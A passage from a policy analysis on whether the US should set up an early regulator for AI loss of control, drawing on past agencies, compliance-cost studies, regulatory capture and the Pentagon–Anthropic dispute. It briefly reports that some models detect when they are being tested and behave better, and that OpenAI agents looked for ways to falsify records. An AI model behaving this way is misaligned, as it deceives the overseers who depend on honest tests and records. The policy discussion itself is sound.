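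Part of the NIH system still operates. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, uses NIH's handling of genetic engineering incidents as one model for AI, along with the incident regimes for nuclear power and aviation. Ortega proposes that developers report any event that weakens their written case that a model is safe. This would catch more near misses than a rule that requires reports only after an injury.

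### Asteroids

In 1980 scientists proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs, and in July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter, but no impact in recorded history had caused mass deaths on Earth. In 1998, under pressure from Congress, NASA adopted a goal of finding, within 10 years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. It announced in 2011 that it had passed 90%, about three years late.

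The second target went worse. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020, but did not fund the new telescope this required. NASA warned in 2007 that it could not start the programme within its budget. By the deadline it had found about 40%. It has since relied mainly on plans for a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, which it planned to launch in 2027.

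NASA did not create its Planetary Defense Coordination Office until January 2016. An asteroid about 20 metres across had exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, injuring more than 1,000 people, and in 2014 NASA's inspector general had criticised the agency's asteroid search programme for being loosely organised and short of staff. The new office had a named head, was responsible for warning the rest of the government, and had no power over any company. In September 2022, in the first test of an asteroid defence on a real asteroid, a NASA spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

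Astronomers can estimate how often asteroid impacts should occur, and new observations can quickly settle whether a particular asteroid is a threat. Supporters of an office for AI loss of control cannot promise anything comparable. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), estimates that impacts that could devastate a city occur about once a century, and those that could devastate the globe about once every 10 million years. In February 2025, the estimated chance that one newly found asteroid would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell almost to zero within a week as more observations came in.

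### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress has already asked one department to study catastrophic risks that include AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. Its definition of a threat covers accidents arising from "emerging technologies" without naming AI. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), names AI as a potential risk if people abused it.

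The committee reasoned that catastrophes are unlikely and hard to foresee, but that the government should be better prepared for them. Its bill would have created a committee of senior officials from across the government. The final law dropped that and gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They have to:

- assess global catastrophic risks within a year, and every 10 years after that;
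- add a section to federal emergency plans on meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe;
- run an exercise within a year of adding it;
- report to Congress on the exercise within another year.

The U.S. Code gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate these assessments and reports. The law also sets no date for the new section of the emergency plans, so a delay in that section would delay the exercise and the report.

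The first assessment was due in December 2023, but Homeland Security published it about 10 months late, based on the date in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024). Willis and colleagues, who wrote the assessment, covered both loss of control and misuse. They found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of AI catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling to compensate for that gap. They listed ways to prevent a catastrophe, such as keeping the ability to modify or withdraw a system. Under response and recovery, they marked AI "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

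That judgment looks too strict even by the assessment's own standards. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to above 80%, yet Willis and colleagues still listed preparations for it, including stockpiles of food and medicine and arrangements to keep the government running. In 2024 it was fair to treat AI differently, because everybody knows what a nuclear weapon does to a city, so planners know what to stockpile. Since the attack on Hugging Face, planners have had at least one AI pathway specific enough to prepare for.

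Congress did act here on an AI harm that had not been demonstrated, but the result was a written assessment. The law made nobody responsible for responding to an escaped model, and it does not require another assessment until December 2033. Anyone who favours naming an official should ask for more than an assessment.

Other governments have been more explicit. The European Union's code of practice for general AI models, published in July 2025, names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must assess. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the EU's binding AI law. They add that a Chinese government-backed framework, also not binding, made preventing loss of control a principle in 2025. South Korea's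 AI safety institute, like Britain's, studies loss of control, which the government listed among the institute's subjects when it opened in November 2024. So loss of control is specific enough to put in a mandate, but these mandates are too recent to show whether naming it makes anyone safer.

### When early action misfired

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected perhaps 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress soon approved $135 million for it. When insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, Congress made the government liable for injuries from the vaccine.

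Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people. The virus never spread beyond the base. Doctors reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, among vaccinated people, and officials stopped the programme in December. Later studies estimated the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the government in 1978. Among other faults, they criticised officials for deciding to make the vaccine and to inject it in a single step, and for setting no point at which to reconsider. The government could have produced the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread, but its health officials feared that a stockpile would reach people too late because flu can cross the country in weeks.

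Supporters of an early AI regulator make much the same argument about build time, so they should take the case seriously. It shows what can happen when a government uses a strong measure on thin evidence, but it is a much weaker argument against preparing one. Writing and rehearsing an AI shutdown procedure is closer to making the vaccine, while forcing every developer to halt is closer to injecting it.

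### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could officials measure the hazard? | Industry at the start | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, people on the ground | Yes, from decades of government launches | One private launch | Licences |
| Rockets, passengers | Only by flying | One company had flown people | Very little until a trigger or a set date |
| Gene splicing | Largely, within about five years | Almost none | None directly, but conditions on grants |
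| Asteroids | Yes, with telescopes | None | None |
| Catastrophic risk law, for AI | Poorly | Large | None |
| Swine flu | They could identify the virus but not predict its spread | Established vaccine makers | None needed, since the government was the buyer |

The early bodies with the best records dealt with hazards that officials could measure, or could learn to measure within a few years. AI loss of control is only partly measurable, because researchers can safely test only some of the behaviour involved. Uuk and colleagues argue that loss of control will tend to look less well supported than equally serious dangers with simpler causes, and that regulators should allow for this when they compare risks. That is reasonable when deciding what to study, but a licensing agency would still need some measure to decide which models pass.

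The AI industry is also larger than the gene-splicing industry was when NIH wrote its guidelines. Genentech, the field's first well-known company, was two months old, and most researchers depended on federal grants. Frontier AI developers have billions of dollars in revenue and do not need NIH's money. The nearest equivalent to a grant condition may be a clause in a federal contract, but a company could give up the contract. The gene-splicing approach is therefore harder to copy, and there is reason to expect that voluntary guidance on loss of control would achieve less.

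Limited powers made the early bodies easier to accept but did not make them effective. NASA's second asteroid target and the catastrophic risk law both put almost no burden on industry, and both produced less than Congress had asked for. But NASA's target specified an asteroid size, a percentage to find and a deadline, so anyone could see how far the agency had fallen short and press for a better telescope. The catastrophic risk law mainly required paperwork. A loss-of-control mandate could follow NASA's example by requiring, for instance, that the office rehearse an AI escape with 90% of large frontier developers within two years.

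### The bodies nobody remembers

These cases are a poor sample because people remember early bodies that did something useful or failed spectacularly, and forget those set up against harms that never appeared. In 1966, for instance, the government set up an Interagency Committee on Back Contamination to protect the Earth from germs that astronauts might bring home from the Moon. NASA built a special laboratory and quarantined the first three crews to land on the Moon. It found no lunar life and dropped the quarantine in 1971. Few people would list that committee as a precedent for AI, although, like the others, it was a response to an undemonstrated harm.

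Nobody seems to know how many oversight bodies the United States has created before the harm occurred. A handful of remembered successes could come from five attempts or 50, so we can't use them to estimate how often the approach works. A fair test would list the dangers officials worried about in some past year, including those they decided to ignore, and track what happened with each. The six hazards in RAND's assessment could serve as that list, though the results would take decades.

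An oversight body that prevents a disaster can also lead people to forget the danger, because they have no disaster to remember. There may have been no gene-splicing epidemic because the committee worked, because the danger never existed, or because scientists would have been careful anyway. Experiments in the late 1970s mostly support the second explanation. Without them, both sides could have kept citing the absence of an epidemic as proof that they were right.

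The cases therefore do not show by what fraction a regulator would reduce the risk, which is the most important figure in a break-even calculation. Tests are also harder to rely on for AI, because some models, unlike bacteria, can detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. The NIH committee could relax its rules because it trusted its experiments. An AI office would first have to establish that a model's good behaviour in a test is evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

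## Whether an early regulator would slow innovation

Even an oversight body that does its job well can cost an industry more than it saves. Opponents of an early AI regulator say it would slow innovation, and it could do so in at least five ways.

| Effect | Designations that could cause it |
|---|---|
| Compliance cost | Incident reports (slightly), audits and standards, licences |
| Delay | Emergency orders, licences, standards a model must meet before use |
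| Uncertainty about future rules | Any of them, if the mandate is vague |
| Barriers to new entrants | Mainly audits and licences |
| Lost ground to China | Anything that holds up American models or makes them much more expensive |

A named official with a response plan could cause only uncertainty, and only if companies expected the office to gain powers.

### What compliance would cost

Nobody seems to have published a full estimate of the compliance burden of California's SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The closest official figure is for the reporting rule proposed under President Biden. The Commerce Department expected it to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the free-market think tank AEI, that trade groups called that figure far too low. Rinehart asked three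 chatbots to act as compliance officers, and they estimated between 280 and 1,140 hours for the first year.

In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart used the same method on a draft of New York's RAISE Act and estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and the draft differed from the final law. But even 2,810 hours at $300 an hour would cost about $840,000, less than 0.2% of the final law's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

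Estimates for the European Union's AI Act vary more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost of complying with the toughest draft rules for general-purpose AI models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model. The low end is about €1.4 million for a €2 billion model. The group was campaigning for strict rules, and it compared the cost with everything a company spends on chips, which lowers the percentage.

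*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates with a lower maximum, €400,000, but a much larger share of development costs, up to 17%. The 17% figure appears to come from a 2021 study paid for by the European Commission and to apply to a company with no quality controls. It is a poor guide to costs for frontier developers, which already test and document their models.

State laws have also stayed close to what companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. That keeps the burden on companies light, but it probably limits how much the laws change what companies do.

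NetChoice objects to audits because they could expose trade secrets. The loss from a leak is harder to estimate than an auditor's fees, and it could be far larger if the leak revealed a training method. Confidentiality rules can reduce this risk but not remove it. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily accepted some of that risk by letting METR examine internal records.

*Automated Compliance* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that some rules should take effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with them. This seems sensible for routine paperwork, but it is riskier for loss of control. A company would be relying on AI to document that its AI was under control, and in July many of OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify records.

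### Delay, and what happened to nuclear power

Waiting for a regulator's approval could cost a developer much more than the paperwork. Suppose a company earns $5 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 20%. Each month of delay would cost it about $83 million in revenue. The company would also have the money it spent on training tied up while it waited. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections that a frontier model of late 2027 will cost $1–3 billion to train.

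Nuclear power is the usual cautionary example of licensing. For decades, an American utility needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it, so it could spend billions of dollars before learning whether it could operate the plant. Officials also sometimes changed the requirements during construction. Like frontier AI, nuclear power involved a few large companies and very expensive projects, so a rule that covers only a few large companies can still be expensive to comply with.

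Licensing alone does not explain the rise in US reactor costs. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, all of which licensed their reactors. Costs rose rapidly in the United States, but they rose much more slowly in many of the other countries and fell in some periods.

A 2020 study led by Philip Eash-Gates attributed more than half of the increase in American nuclear plant construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. But a rule that forces a crew to redo its work also raises the cost of supervision, so the study does not show how much of the overall increase regulation caused.

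This evidence applies to licences and to standards that a model must meet before use. It hardly applies to incident reports, which do not delay anyone. Even for licences, the comparison with reactors is imperfect, because a developer trains a model in months and can modify it afterwards, while a reactor takes years to build and is hard to change. The most useful lesson is probably to settle the requirements before companies invest. Congress could not yet do this for loss of control, because there is no agreed test for it.

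### Uncertainty with and without a regulator

Companies may postpone an investment if they can't predict the rules. A vague mandate would make the rules harder to predict, but having no regulator can do the same. In August the White House told a handful of companies that it would not publish its framework for reviewing advanced models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that other firms might stay out of the voluntary reviews because they knew too little about them. Adam Thierer, who usually opposes new AI rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

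Lori Trahan argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Thierer and Trahan disagree about regulation, but both object to undisclosed criteria, which companies cannot plan around.

Evidence from medical devices suggests that companies wait longer for approval when a regulator lacks clear criteria. The economist Ariel Dora Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited about seven months, or 34%, longer than those that followed. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference, but waits fell once the Food and Drug Administration published objective guidelines. An AI licensing agency created now would have no such guidelines to publish, so its first applicants could face long waits.

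### Would it keep out new companies?

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and take on other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used patents to test whether companies innovate less to avoid these duties. Among about 182,000 firms, the share with a patent generally rose with size but dipped just below 50 employees.

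They also studied how 20,640 manufacturing exporters responded when foreign demand for their products rose. Larger firms usually filed more new patents, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than their size would suggest. The economists then used a model to estimate that, across the whole economy, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%. The loss was confined to minor improvements, apparently because firms that expected to cross the size threshold preferred to pursue innovations large enough to justify coming under the rules.

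Although a firm with 49 employees can easily stay at that size, a developer that has spent nearly $1 billion on AI is unlikely to stop there to avoid a yearly audit. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold would be easier to avoid, because a company could train a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations. As training becomes more efficient, the company might give up little capability by doing so. The law would then lose some coverage, but innovation might hardly slow.

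The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, is a more dramatic example. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the rate of new entries fell by 47.2%. Because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, the missing ones would have included some hits. The economists estimated a long-run loss to consumers of 32%.

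In a 2022 response, University of Oxford researchers disputed that the law caused the drop in apps on Google's store. Google was purging outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and nearly 117,000 apps disappeared from the store in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store was subject to the same law and had no similar drop.

This makes the one-third figure hard to trust. The objection applies less to the economists' survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law probably deterred some small developers, but it is unclear how many.

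The result does not apply well to frontier AI. The GDPR covers anyone who processes Europeans' personal data, including a student with one app. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would cover roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, and even its lowest tier would cover only developers with training runs that few can afford. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

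Thresholds can still be badly drawn. The trade group Chamber of Progress warned that rules based on computing costs could label harmless systems as risky and overlook smaller dangerous ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Large developers could also try to shape the rules to disadvantage smaller rivals.

### When regulation has helped

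Investors sometimes value information that companies would not choose to disclose. In 1964 Congress extended financial disclosure rules to large American companies whose shares traded outside the main stock exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that, between the law's proposal and its taking effect, shares in the most affected companies outperformed those of unaffected companies by 11.5% to 22.1%, after adjusting for other differences.

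This evidence is more relevant to mandatory reports and audits than the French study or the app study, because it concerns disclosure by larger companies. But higher share prices do not necessarily mean more innovation. Shareholders also benefit directly from honest accounts, while much of the benefit of reporting an escaped model goes to people with no stake in the company.

Other research links regulation to more innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found that innovation rose in American states after they made it harder to fire workers. One explanation is that employees take more risks on new ideas when their employer can't threaten to fire them and keep the profits. But another study of the same laws found lower productivity, so their overall effect is disputed.

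### What the White House and the companies want

This summer the White House considered an option between regulation and purely voluntary promises. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Treasury and White House officials began planning one. In August, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called Trump to object, and the work stopped, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI大佬白呼吁了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired report.

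The administration chose the Accord instead. On the day the companies signed it, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the signatories, said that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

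Developers are divided. OpenAI publicly supports the FRONTIER Act, while Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have played down fears of runaway AI. The Washington Examiner reported, though, that many in the industry want one national standard instead of differing state laws.

There is some evidence that overlapping rules burden companies. In *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), an interview study, companies struggled more with the overlap between the EU's AI Act and other laws, such as those on medical devices, than with the act itself. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study with support from the German AI Association.

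The United States has only a small patchwork of state laws on frontier models so far. California's and New York's laws cover nearly the same companies but set different reporting deadlines. A federal regulator would save developers work only if its rules replaced state requirements or it accepted the same documents as the states. Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, so it would need to share forms and deadlines with the states to save developers much work.

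### Would the United States lose ground to China?

The Trump administration initially favoured light regulation, partly to help American companies compete with China, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The worry is that rules would slow American developers while Chinese developers catch up, though how much ground American developers would lose depends on what the rules delay.

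Suppose American models are four months ahead of Chinese ones and each must wait 30 days before release. The lead in released models shrinks to three months and stays there, because companies can work on the next model while they wait. The delays can add up if companies must instead get permission before training a model or using it internally. With the same 30-day wait, a company that trains three generations a year, each building on the last, could lose 90 days every year. The argument that regulation would help China catch up is therefore much stronger against a licence to train than against a review before release, and it has little force against requiring incident reports.

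Trump said in September that the United States was "leading by a lot". If he is right, the country has room for some caution. Bruce Schneier estimates the lead at a few months, which would leave less room for delay. Supporters of light regulation could also argue that the lead exists because companies have been free to move quickly.

Some oversight could protect America's lead over China. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they secure their model weights, the files that contain a trained model (Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A rival that steals those files gets the model without paying to train it. China may also be showing some restraint. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. But Chinese guidance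 on loss of control is not binding, so American officials can't assume that developers there would slow down too.

### Would an accident chill innovation more?

Supporters of early regulation argue that the worst thing for AI innovation would be a serious accident with no regulator in charge, because the public would lose trust and Congress would overreact. They often point to Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. In a break-even calculation, innovation lost after an AI accident would count as part of the damage.

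An accident can evidently do an industry great harm without killing anybody. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. Even so, the government stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and many reactors then under construction took longer and cost more. American utilities did not order another reactor for about three decades.

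The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cannot show that an accident does more damage to an industry that lacks a regulator, because the nuclear industry had one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could refuse licences and shut reactors down, but it prevented neither the accident nor the reaction to it. The industry was also in trouble before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only about a dozen from 1975 to 1978, as electricity demand grew more slowly and costs rose.

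The history of nuclear power shows the value of sharing information about smaller failures. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they misread their instruments. Operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake 18 months later, and nobody had warned them. After that accident, the industry set up its own institute to share such lessons. An AI office that received incident reports and passed on warnings could do this before a serious accident, while slowing innovation much less than licensing would.

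The export controls of June 2026 are better evidence for the supporters' argument, although they followed a security weakness rather than an accident. The government had no narrower power designed for the problem, and every customer lost access to two models. A regulator that could order a specific repair might have caused less disruption. The FRONTIER Act would allow restrictions short of suspension, but a cautious official could still choose suspension.

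## Regulatory capture and political misuse

A regulator's officials may not be trying to protect the public, although the arguments about innovation assume they are. The companies an agency oversees can get it to serve their own interests, which economists call regulatory capture, or a politician can use it against a company that has fallen out of favour. People who want a loss-of-control regulator now and people who want to wait both cite these dangers.

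### What counts as capture

In the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A company can gain a great deal from a favourable rule and will spend heavily to get it, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start since 1938.

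Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and worked for this shift. Industry support for a rule is not enough to show capture, because a rule that companies like may also be a good one.

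Carpenter and Moss distinguished strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely different regulator. Under weak capture, regulation does less good than it should but is still better than nothing. Only the prospect of strong capture is a reason to have no regulator.

Companies can also capture an agency by controlling what it knows, without bribing or lobbying anyone. Political misuse, by contrast, doesn't require industry's help. An official might halt one company's model for criticising the government and leave a similar model alone.

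### Three captured agencies?

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In the mid-1960s the commission's experts updated an estimate of the damage from a major reactor accident and found that it could be worse than first estimated, but the commission did not release their work until 1973. The next year Congress split the agency and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

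The Minerals Management Service leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that revenue staff had taken gifts from oil companies, and some had used drugs or had sex with the companies' employees. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. Within a month the Interior Secretary announced he would break up the agency.

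The FAA had less of a formal conflict of interest, because Congress had largely removed promoting aviation from its mission in 1996. But it let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure". Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about the flight-control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

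The Boeing case comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test because there is evidence of both intent and harm. The nuclear case is weaker because the government wanted more reactors and might have favoured the industry even without pressure.

The nuclear case still shows a risk of acting early. A government that creates a regulator while trying to build up an industry may give both jobs to the same people, and in the nuclear case Congress took 20 years to separate them. The FRONTIER Act would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. The 737 MAX shows a risk of acting late, since a regulator that starts far behind the companies in expertise may have to rely on theirs. But all three agencies were more than 25 years old when these failures led to changes, so the cases provide little evidence about whether a regulator's founding date makes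 capture more likely.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with policy experts in government, universities and think tanks, none of whom worked for a developer of general AI models at the time. The lead researcher showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

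| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer what officials discuss, for example by presenting rules as a handicap in a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, and meet officials privately or at dinners | 13 |
| Academic influence | Fund university research or supply its computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts, or publicise only the flattering ones | 9 |
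| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media influence | Shape news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main worry was that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and two doubted it. One said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

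The sample is small, and showing people a list may have prompted some of their answers. The interviews also date from early 2024. Because companies had not yet sold their products successfully, one expert doubted that they wanted to shut out rivals, but companies have since had that success. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes Carpenter and Moss's test hard to apply, because people have to agree on the public interest before they can show that a policy departs from it.

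Public comments on federal AI proposals suggest that companies are not swamping officials with technical evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

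Commenters often cited their own work, but businesses did not do so notably more than others. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of these self-citations, and civil society organisations were the largest group among them. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies can control what regulators know through public comments alone.

The finding does not rule out regulatory capture by the companies, because they can make their case in private meetings and the study could not measure whether any comment changed a rule. The finding is also consistent with the evidence that companies disclose selectively.

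### Would the leading companies write the rules?

Opponents of an early regulator expect today's leading AI companies to design it for their own benefit. In his 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen borrowed an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. He cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives who want a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

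Naming a regulator early could make capture easier. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, most of whom work for the dominant companies. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared AI with nuclear power in the 1950s, because so few credible specialists are independent of the industry and likely to stay so. Another suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, which would cost them little extra and force their competitors to catch up.

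Other groups might try to capture the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and many others, who could press a central regulator to slow AI down. This is a better argument against a general AI regulator than against one limited to loss of control, because a lawyers' association, for example, would gain little from rules about test environments.

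Supporters can answer that the bills exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, and that a motive is not proof of harm, since Anthropic could profit from a rule that also protects the public. The accusers have interests too, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. The leading companies also disagree with each other, and it is hard to see how a duty to report escaped models would help the companies whose models are most likely to escape.

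The charge is stronger against licences and audits. But the experts' answers suggest a different danger, that the leading companies will get rules that require them to do almost nothing new. That would usually be weak capture, which is a reason to write better rules rather than to wait.

### Would waiting leave the companies in charge?

Companies can also set the standards when there is no regulator. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its report. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter qualifications, but the Accord does lack these definitions.

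An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this gap matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For two years, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the system for a random share of 473 plants. These plants got a randomly chosen auditor, a central fund paid the fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to say which mattered most. Checking an AI company's controls is also harder than measuring pollution, which gives auditors more room to be lenient.

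If the Accord's audits become normal practice, Congress may later copy them into law, and industry may have more influence by then. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose 120% in 2023 and industry had hired 85% of them. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) already see industry's influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

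If AI companies are already so powerful, that can count against acting now, because they might capture a new regulator from its first day. Waiting does not always help industry. The government broke up the oil companies' regulator within weeks of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, even though those companies had decades of influence in Washington. But by then 11 people had died, and oil was still pouring into the Gulf of Mexico.

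The FRONTIER Act would guard against capture by having the government license the private assessors and check their independence. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which favours private regulators, concedes that private regulators may help their customers cheat, but argues that government could watch five or ten of them more easily than 1,000 companies. That advantage almost disappears for frontier AI, because the bill's top tier covers only about five companies, which officials could inspect directly if they had the staff.

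### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The main American example of alleged political misuse in AI began as a contract dispute. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its models without the restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.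 The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March.

The government has a serious argument that the armed forces have to decide how to operate within the law and need to know their tools will work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a vendor with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that commanders should not have to bear.

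Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its speech. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining justification was its distrust of the company. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic about a new contract draft, saying "we are very close here". The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

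On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. At the hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its maker could be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

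Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

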